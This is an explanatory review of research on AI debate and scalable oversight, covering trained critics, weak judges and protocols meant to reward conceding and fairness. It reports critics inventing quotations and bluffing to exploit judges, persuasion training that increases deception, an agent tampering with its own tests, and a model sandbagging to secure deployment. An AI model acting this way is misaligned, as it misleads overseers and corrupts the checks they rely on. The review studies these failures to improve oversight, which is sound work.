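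DeepMind's judge held up better than the weak judge in these runs. DeepMind suggests that Wells and colleagues had to tightly limit their debater's reasoning because it could already solve most of its problems at the start. But DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed the judge until the researchers limited the length of critiques, so the two studies differ less than they seem to. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews both studies and calls preventing exploitation of the judge an open challenge.

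### Selecting critiques instead of training critics

Best-of-N selection is a substitute for training that takes less compute. Researchers generate many outputs from an unchanged model and keep the ones the judge rates highest. In 2026, Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, applied this method to both the proposer and the critic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal proof, and then 50 critiques of every solution. After each critique, a weaker Qwen model estimated how likely the proposer was to be right.

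When the researchers selected programming solutions by the judge's rating alone, stronger selection led to worse solutions. Adding an ordinary critique generally made the selected solutions more accurate. Choosing the most damaging critique instead made almost no further difference on average, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

DeepMind's preliminary runs suggest that training does not work the same way. Critics that DeepMind did not train along with the proposer did no better than having no critic, and sometimes worse. Selection among 50 outputs is also a much weaker pressure than a long training run, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may become useful only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one. If training did work the same way, developers could get most of the benefit of debate from a critic they never rewarded for winning,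 and the reward would not endanger the critic's willingness to concede.

The study can't show whether selection removes concessions, because the prompts forbade the critic to concede or even hedge. But one pair of critiques illustrates what selection favours. The solution under attack used a wrong formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a branching network. In both critiques, the critic tested the formula on a network of two points joined to a centre, where the formula gives 6. In one, the critic also calculated 6 and admitted that the formula matched, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. In the other, the critic calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge put the solution's chance at zero.

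The correct value is 5. The first step always reaches a new point, and each later attempt to reach the other point takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. So this network does refute the formula, but both critics got the sum wrong. Selection favoured the mistake that supported a confident attack over the one that led to an admission. Because the verdict was correct, anyone who looked only at verdicts could easily miss the critic's faulty argument.

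### The earlier case for training to win

The argument for rewarding wins rests largely on two studies from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive through prompting and selection rather than training. Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, but in consultancy they became less accurate as the consultants got better. Michael adds that this comparison was somewhat unfair to consultancy, because the model judge believed the consultant around 90% of the time.

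In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael then trained models to debate. The debaters could read a short story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. One debater argued for the correct answer to a question about the story, and the other argued for a tempting wrong answer. For training, the researchers generated pairs of speeches for the same side, estimated how confident the judge would be in that side at the end of the debate after each speech, and made the debater more likely to give the speech with the higher estimate.

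The starting model won 31% of its debates against other versions from the same training run, and the final model won 67%. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final model, although the researchers never rewarded the debaters for the judge's accuracy. Training consultants to persuade the same judge did not similarly improve its accuracy.

The debaters' speeches also became more informative, with 96% more quoted words by the end of training. The consultants' speeches contained 70% fewer, though that estimate is very uncertain, and 98% of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' success carried over almost perfectly to a judge that had played no part in training, and much better than the consultants' did, so the debaters had apparently learned something more general than how to exploit one judge.

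This is evidence that training to win can improve how a model argues. But the debaters were quoting the story rather than each other, so the extra quotations don't show that they represented opponents more fairly. They also seem to have gained little from replying to each other. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's speeches. Debates in which each side gave one speech simultaneously, so that nobody could reply, worked as well as debates with two speeches per side.

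A published exchange between two copies of the fully trained debater gives some idea of why. The copies debate why a family in a story is travelling. One claims that the story explicitly gives a missionary motive, and the other that it explicitly gives a financial one, but neither quotes a passage that says so. In the second round, each dismisses the other's argument as a misinterpretation, in nearly the same words. Their quotations are genuine, but both copies overstate what the quotations prove, and a judge who cannot read the story has little basis for deciding which copy overstates more. One exchange can't show how common this is.

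When an audience member asked whether rewarding good debaters would also reward manipulation, Michael replied that we have to rely on the other debater to point it out. He added that judges could refuse to accept arguments from debaters who break agreed rules of good faith. His own study gives little support for relying on the other debater, since the debaters' refutations barely affected the verdicts. When DeepMind's runs included a rebuttal, it helped the judge but did not stop the critic from bluffing.

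### Persuasion with no opponent to answer

Studies of persuasion show the effects of training on approval when nobody can reply. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities chose between them, and the researchers trained the model to write more like the majority's choice. In one version, the model also learned to predict what the readers thought.

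Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for deception. The table shows the share of messages it flagged before training and after the version of training that included readers' thoughts.

| Type of deception | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
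| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception mostly rose, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. El and Zou report the largest change, in Qwen's social media posts, as an increase of 188.6%. That figure is accurate but sounds more alarming than a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts became less deceptive. Deception also probably did not always persuade readers. In the simpler version of the training, Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose by more than half, but its pitches beat those of the untrained model only 50.08% of the time.

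In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models persuaded almost 77,000 people on 707 political issues, and checked over 466,000 of the models' factual claims. Post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

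The models in that study persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. The story debaters also learned to offer more information, and their judges became more accurate. But those judges could trust that the debaters' quotations were genuine, because the protocol verified them. People in the political conversations had no such guarantee, and no opponent disputed the model's claims.

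A proposer seems to be more honest when an opponent has read its argument and has a reason to find fault with it. These audiences didn't hear from such an opponent, and competition alone doesn't supply one. El and Zou's messages competed for the same readers, but neither side could reply to the other's message. DeepMind tried something similar by showing the judge two separate solutions and rewarding the one the judge preferred, and the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored a single solution.

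### DeepMind's defence of a lying critic

In the blog post that accompanies DeepMind's paper, both titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues defend the critic's role. When developers deploy the model, they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critique and any rebuttal. The critic's purpose is to challenge that first answer as strongly as possible during training. The team compares it to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may therefore lie even when the protocol is working correctly.

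The results support part of this argument. The proposer's answers improved in DeepMind's runs while the critic was bluffing, and in Wells and colleagues' runs while the critic was condemning everything. These results also fit Cohen's distinction between a praiseworthy arguer and praiseworthy argumentation.

The comparison with an attorney is less convincing. A defence lawyer may keep quiet about a client's guilt but may not forge a document, and inventing quotations, as the critic does, is closer to forgery. The critic's task also resembles a prosecutor's more than a defender's, because it argues against someone else's answer, and legal systems demand more candour from prosecutors. The DeepMind team admits that the critic fell short of the team's ideal. Besides real objections, the critiques contained what the team calls silly, surface-level attempts to convince the judge, including demands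 that the judge rule against a catastrophic and irrefutable flaw.

Bluffing by the critic can also damage training unless the judge rejects most of the false objections, because the proposer loses reward for a correct answer each time one persuades the judge. In preliminary runs at DeepMind, accuracy collapsed when the critic could write as much as it liked.

The team's own plans weaken the claim that only the first answer matters. The team suggests that developers could train a model by debate, then sometimes run the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour. People would then be relying on the critic's accusations, which give them very little information if the critic almost never approves an answer.

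### One model in two roles

The proposer and critic are the same network with different prompts, and rewards from both roles adjust the same weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. Discarding the critic's output therefore doesn't remove what the model learned by writing it, and the model that developers deploy to answer questions has been rewarded for bluffing.

DeepMind's transcripts are somewhat reassuring on this point. The critic invented quotations when the judge was weakened, but the proposer's first answers looked much as they had with the stronger judge. When critics with a 150-word limit became more aggressive, the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Adding a rebuttal made the proposer's later turn accusatory, but the proposer's first answer improved. The model seems to have learned to behave differently depending on the turn. But training kept rewarding first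 answers that convinced the judge, and this could have suppressed any of the critic's habits that didn't help a first answer. Ordinary conversation after training has no such reward to keep the roles apart.

Research on other kinds of training gives more cause for concern. DeepMind's paper cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who observed that learning to exploit a reward can lead to wider misbehaviour. El and Zou cite Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples began to act harmfully or deceptively in other areas. Both studies show that habits can spread, but neither trained debaters, so they don't establish that a critic's habits would spread too.

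DeepMind also relies on this possibility in its case for debate. Its blog post describes a coding agent that earns reward by tampering with the tests of its own work. The team warns that if this happened often enough, the model might come to act in general as if the ends justify the means. Debate is supposed to prevent that by catching the tampering. But a critic that earns reward by inventing quotations is also rewarded for dishonesty, and it is hard to see why one habit would spread but not the other.

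One possible answer is that the tampering agent knows it is going against the user's wishes, while the critic is doing its job. Lawyers who argue one side in court don't usually become liars at home. If models draw a similar distinction, the wording of the critic's prompt could affect the model's character even though it didn't change how the critic behaved. Under the "Honest Broker" prompt, the model repeatedly earned reward for disobeying an instruction to be truthful. When it refused to confirm a correct answer under the alternative prompt, it was at least doing what the researchers had asked. The alternative prompt may therefore be safer, though neither prompt permitted the model to invent quotations. DeepMind did not compare how the two prompts affected the model outside debate.

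The researchers also trained models on only a fifth of the problems. A model that learned from true answers then did noticeably worse on new problems, while a model that learned from the judge's approval, without a critic, lost much less of its ability to win approval. They infer that the ability to persuade or exploit a judge carries over to new questions more readily than mathematical skill does, perhaps because a judge makes the same kinds of error on many questions. The broad definition of an argumentative virtue or vice requires a disposition that appears across many debates. The experiment did not test whether this disposition also appears outside debates.

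The critic's habits are most likely to appear in work that resembles the critic's. Users often ask assistants to review a proof, a piece of code or a colleague's plan. Someone who submits a correct proof that 6 divides n³ − n needs to hear that it is correct, which the critic learned not to say. Researchers could give such proofs to the model before and after debate training, with no judge or reward, and count how often it confirms them. They could also train the two roles as separate models, which would keep the critic's habits out of the deployed one. DeepMind notes that this would double the memory needed for training.

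## Protocols that reward conceding and fairness

A critic that never confirms a correct proof is doing what its reward trained it to do, so the obvious remedy is to change the reward. Researchers have tried several alternatives, but few of these involved training debaters in front of a judge, and some of the most natural rule changes have only been proposed.

### A critic that may agree

The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reads the proposer's answer and chooses whether to agree with it. Neither debater may change position after that. They then give two rounds of speeches, each written without seeing the other's speech from the same round, and a weaker judge decides whether the answer is correct. Under the rules in the prompts, both debaters can win if the answer is correct and the critic agrees, and the critic loses if it disputes an answer that the judge accepts.

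The researchers did not train any of these models, so winning and losing were only described in their instructions. The experiment can show whether a judge benefits from a critic that is free to concede, but not whether rewarding such a critic would make its concessions more honest.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge can't score well by accepting every answer. The consultants here defended their own answers.

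| Debater and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
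| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in the first five rows. But in the fifth row, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer, so the critic may have only cancelled the effect of the proposer's self-defence. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair on code depended on the set-up. It fell to about 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, and to about 3 when they kept the original instructions but used a judge as large as the debaters.

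These critics conceded readily. The error rates published for code and puzzles imply that they agreed with 84% to 99% of correct answers, depending on the pair, and with 22% to 53% of wrong ones. The gap between the two rates distinguishes a good critic from a merely agreeable one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the widest gap, at 99% and 22%. The larger gpt-oss model confirmed almost as many correct answers (96%) but also accepted 53% of the wrong ones, which makes it closer to Cohen's Concessionaire.

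A critic can agree with a correct answer without having examined it. In one mathematics debate, the critic accepted the central step of an argument without checking it. The final answer happened to be right, so the critic would have earned the full reward under a protocol that rewards taking the correct side.

The rule against changing position also prevents critics from withdrawing opposition that rests on a mistake. In one puzzle, the critic worked out the right grid, misread a 6 in the proposer's identical grid as a 7, and objected. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated the objection. In a programming debate, a critic traced the proposer's code but left out a line that updates a counter, and repeated the mistake after the proposer pointed it out. Under the rules, both critics could still have conceded the particular point.

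### When the judge takes the critic's word

A single critique helped about as much as a full debate. For the three pairs that improved on code and puzzles, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94% to 99% of cases. The researchers explain that the first critique shows a capable judge what to check, and more argument rarely changes the result. They measured only verdicts, so rebuttals could still be useful in training.

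The other pairs had two problems. Their critics were hardly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their judges often summarised the criticism instead of testing it. The smaller gpt-oss model did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate and 16% after a single critique. (These figures come from a Claude Opus model that labelled samples of transcripts, with no human check on its labels.)

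In one of the gpt-oss debates, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right output was 1. The critic raised this input but misstated what the program would print. The judge wrongly replied that the code contained a special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The judge also committed a straw man by answering a distorted version of something the critic had said earlier.

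Even the better judges may have relied on the critic more than their transcripts suggest. Elasky and colleagues report that the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but the researchers think that much of the judge's success was "rubber stamping". If so, a judge's verdict is a poor basis for rewarding correct concessions, because a critic that the judge always believes will appear correct whichever side it takes.

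A commenter on the post objected that this was less an adversarial debate than a "scaffolded grader", meaning a way of helping a model mark answers. In reply, the researchers described a reward they hope to use in training. When the debaters disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, each gets zero unless both are wrong, in which case both lose.

In the earlier invented example, the judge accepted a correct answer 95% of the time after a confirmation and 80% after a baseless attack. If a win is worth 1 point and any loss is worth −1, confirming now scores −0.05 on average and attacking scores −0.60. The critic would attack a correct answer only if the judge would then reject it nearly half the time.

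But the reward would also discourage critics from raising smaller doubts. With a judge who is always right, a critic that thinks the answer has probability *p* of being wrong expects 2*p* − 1 from disagreeing and −*p* from agreeing, so it does better by agreeing when *p* is below one third. Two debaters could also avoid losses by agreeing on any wrong answer that the judge is likely to accept.

### Rewarding the critic for the truth

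Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes two side experiments that trained only the critic. A fixed model wrote the solutions, and this time the researchers used the right answers to set the reward. In one version, the critic earned reward for correctly classifying a solution as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other, it earned reward when the judge reached the true verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as refute wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

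The first result suggests that a model like the critic in DeepMind's main runs can recognise a correct solution, so the critic must have stopped conceding for some other reason. The second suggests that this ability is not enough to keep a critic conceding. DeepMind proposes that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its judgements too rarely, but it did not study the transcripts of these experiments in detail.

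Both rewards encourage conceding at the right time but not arguing well. A critic can classify a solution correctly without giving any reason. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth needs to give reasons, but it receives the same reward for an invented quotation as for a sound objection if either leads the judge to the right verdict.

Both also need an answer key, which can be wrong. The researchers who let the critic agree reviewed BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, and an automated evaluation flagged problems in 646 of them. One task called for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and the last. January 1 to January 10 should give ten entries, but the test required nine. A critic rewarded according to this key would lose for agreeing with a program that followed the instructions.

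DeepMind also tried allowing draws. In preliminary runs, this did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. A draw would let a critic with no real objection stop attacking without losing. But if a draw gave each side half the reward, a proposer with a wrong answer would have just as much incentive to accept one.

Word limits worked better, and DeepMind enforced them by reducing the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. Without a cap, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Runs with caps of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy. DeepMind thinks debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default, unless designers restrict them in some way. It admits, however, that its caps leave the critic too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

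A word cap restrains a bad habit but doesn't reward a good one, and it may leave critics less room to represent the proposer fairly. Quoting the proposer's rule that a number divisible by two numbers is divisible by their product would use more than a fifth of a 50-word critique. Designers could exclude exact quotations from the count, since software can verify them, but a critic might then quote at length to overwhelm the judge.

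### Teaching a model when to yield

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, used conversations with no judge or winner. Two small models discussed trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the model wrote several alternative replies, some persuasive in different ways and others receptive or resistant to what it had just read. The researchers gave a reply one point if it contained the right answer, and another point for each right answer in the conversation branches that followed from it. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, and balanced the training data so that examples of resisting did not outnumber examples of yielding.

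For comparison, they trained some models only on examples of yielding and others only on examples of resisting. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first two columns of figures come from conversations in which the other speaker proposed a wrong or a right answer. The last column comes from a separate test with repeated attempts at persuasion.

| Training | Kept a right answer | Adopted a right answer | Adopted misinformation |
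|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Yielding only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 85.8% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 15.1% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 22.7% |

A test that measured only resistance to misinformation would have ranked the model trained to resist highest, even though that model almost never accepted a correction and in some runs refused to answer questions at all. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tests both resistance to misinformation and acceptance of correction. It first records the model's answer, then applies three turns of misleading persuasion if the answer was right or three turns of correction if it was wrong.

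The untrained model also gave way when the challenge contained no argument. When the researchers replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. After balanced training, its accuracy stayed at about 73%.

Published examples resemble Cohen's failed arguers. In one conversation, a model correctly answered that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931, and the other speaker then claimed it was 1998. The version trained only to yield apologised and accepted 1998. In another, the other speaker correctly said that Martin Peters had scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, but the version trained only to resist insisted that it was an own goal by a German player. The balanced version gave the right answer in both conversations.

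Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked at what made a smaller balanced model switch answers. The probabilities the model assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice with about 96% accuracy. The speakers' apparent confidence made no significant difference, which is encouraging because a debater could otherwise win concessions by sounding sure. But a model that adopts whichever answer it finds more plausible may be consulting its own knowledge rather than weighing the other side's reasons. The researchers also note that they can't tell whether a model has been persuaded or is only saying it agrees.

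*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) tests more directly whether the reward matters. It trains a model (Qwen3-8B) to answer a question, face a challenge, rule on the disagreement and give a final answer. Before training, the model abandoned a correct answer on 10.3% of questions. The rate fell to 1.0% after training that rewarded both the ruling and the final answer, and to 2.9% when the format required a ruling but the reward ignored it. It rose to 15.0% after training on a second attempt with no opposing view to rule on.

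A model that rarely abandons correct answers may simply be stubborn, so evaluations should also measure how often it accepts good corrections. Because the reward favors correcting a flawed first answer, a model might also learn to give one on purpose, or to copy the challenger. However, copying became less common with the reward. The final answer matched the challenger's about 70% of the time when the exchange was unrewarded, and about 40% when the reward covered the ruling.

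All this training relied on known answers and had no competing zero-sum reward. Developers could teach a model when to concede before training it to debate, but a later reward for winning might undo that training, much as such a reward overrode DeepMind's instruction to confirm correct solutions.

### Rewarding admissions separately

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking is asked for a report in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep any reward it got for the answer and receive more for admitting that it cheated.

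In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. When asked for sentences of 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge became worse at detecting such failures. The confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them, and by the end of training the model admitted nearly all its failures.

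*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a judge that a model can fool during a task may still reward honesty when the model is asked to confess. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the judge, so trickery has a higher expected reward. When later asked to confess, the model might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a denial. But it can easily show how it cheated, and if the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, admitting has a higher expected reward than denying.

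Training improved confessions mainly in cases where the model had misbehaved. One apparent exception was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The model often admitted to giving wrong answers but left out its reason, which was to avoid a score that would have kept it from being deployed. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about without revealing problems they didn't think to ask about.

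Nobody appears to have tried this in AI debate, though it would suit debate well. After the verdict, developers could ask the critic whether it believed its objection and whether its quotations were exact. The critic could easily admit to inventing a quotation, and developers could easily check. It would be less likely to confess to a mistaken objection that it believed, since OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from this kind of confusion.

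The separation would be hard to preserve. If the judge saw the confession before deciding, the critic would lose the debate by admitting a bluff. If developers used confessions to correct verdicts afterwards, the critic would lose its reward. If neither happened, the critic would keep earning reward, first for bluffing and then for admitting it. That would reward candour after the argument, but not willingness to concede during it. As OpenAI says, confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

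### Penalties for baseless criticism

A more direct change would be to take points from the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is baseless. This would reward fairness and, less directly, conceding when there is nothing to object to. The penalty would have to be large enough to outweigh the gains from undetected bluffs, and someone would have to decide when an objection is baseless. If the judge decides, the proposer has a reason to call every objection baseless.

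A critic could escape the penalty by hinting at a mistake without stating one. For example, "The judge should look hard at step four" gives the proposer nothing to refute. The honest critics most at risk of being penalized are those who suspect a mistake but can't locate it, and those whose sound objection is too difficult for the judge. Both would learn to keep quiet, even though they are the critics designers most need on hard questions.

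Designers could avoid much of this by penalising only falsehoods that software can detect. A program can compare a quotation with the proposer's text, or run the proposer's code on the input that supposedly breaks it. Software would almost certainly detect these falsehoods, so a modest penalty would be enough to deter them, and the critic could raise uncertain objections without being penalised. The critic could still distort the proposer's view in a paraphrase, and would have more reason to do so once invented quotations no longer helped it win.

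*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends rewarding critics for objections that someone can test, such as a small counterexample, and for stating which premise would change the verdict. This would favour a critic who offers 12 as a counterexample to a divisibility proof over one who only calls the proof unconvincing. But some important criticisms can't be tested this way. For example, a critic who thinks a research plan addresses the wrong question can't supply an input on which the plan fails.

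### Simultaneous final statements

If both debaters wrote their closing statements at the same time, the critic would lose the advantage of speaking last, but this wouldn't directly reward any virtue. A critic could still agree at first and then attack in its closing statement, when the proposer would have no chance to reply.

Designers would therefore also need to forbid new objections in the closing statements. A critic could evade the ban by presenting a new objection as a clarification of an old one. The ban would also stop a critic from raising a real flaw it noticed late, perhaps because the proposer's last reply revealed it. As a compromise, a new objection could reopen the debate for one more exchange, with a limit on the number of reopenings so that neither side can stall.

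Elasky and colleagues already had their debaters speak simultaneously but did not compare this with taking turns. The judge still had to read one speech before the other, and the researchers always put the critic's second. Varying the order would be an easy improvement.

### Choosing sides

Letting debaters choose which answer to defend rewards open-mindedness before the debate. It can also reward flattery, as when Carro and colleagues' models changed their answers to suit a judge's supposed opinions.

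The main danger is that both debaters choose the same answer and nobody makes the case against it. The critics who were free to agree accepted at least a fifth of the wrong answers on code and puzzles, and over half in the two worst pairs. Elasky and colleagues also abandoned an early design in which two debaters each proposed a solution, because debaters judged only on their final answers had no reason to engage with each other.

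A designer could respond by appointing a devil's advocate in a random share of the debates where both sides agree, and telling the judge about the appointment. The judge would then hear the best available objection without mistaking it for the critic's opinion. Rewarding the advocate for winning would bring back the problem that free choice was meant to solve, so its reward would need to depend on something else, such as whether its factual claims pass a fact-check.

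### Approving the restatement

A protocol could bar a debater from replying until it has restated the opposing argument in a form its opponent accepts. This is the only one of these proposals that directly rewards fair representation. The critic who drops "consecutive" from the proposer's claim could not continue until it restored the word.

In a zero-sum debate, however, the proposer gains by refusing to approve the critic's restatements. It can reject accurate ones to use up the critic's word limit, or insist on an improved version of its argument. Suppose the critic accurately restates the faulty rule about divisors. The proposer might approve only a restatement that adds the missing condition about common factors, which would leave the critic no error to expose. The safest argument would be one too vague to restate, since the proposer could reject every attempt.

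The critic can fake fairness too, by restating the argument accurately and then attacking something else. Sympathetic paraphrase is also a persuasive technique. In a stress test for *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the prompt instructs a debater to mirror the other party's framing and "soften contradictions into small refinements" in order to win that party over to its own position.

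Barnes and Christiano used saved copies of debaters for cross-examination, and similar copies could make it harder for a proposer to abuse its right to approve restatements. A copy of the proposer, saved when it stated the rule, would decide whether the critic's restatement was accurate. Because the copy would not have seen the objection, it would have less incentive to demand a convenient rewording. It might still reject every paraphrase in anticipation of an attack. Designers could discourage this by letting the critic quote the original words exactly whenever the copy rejects a paraphrase.
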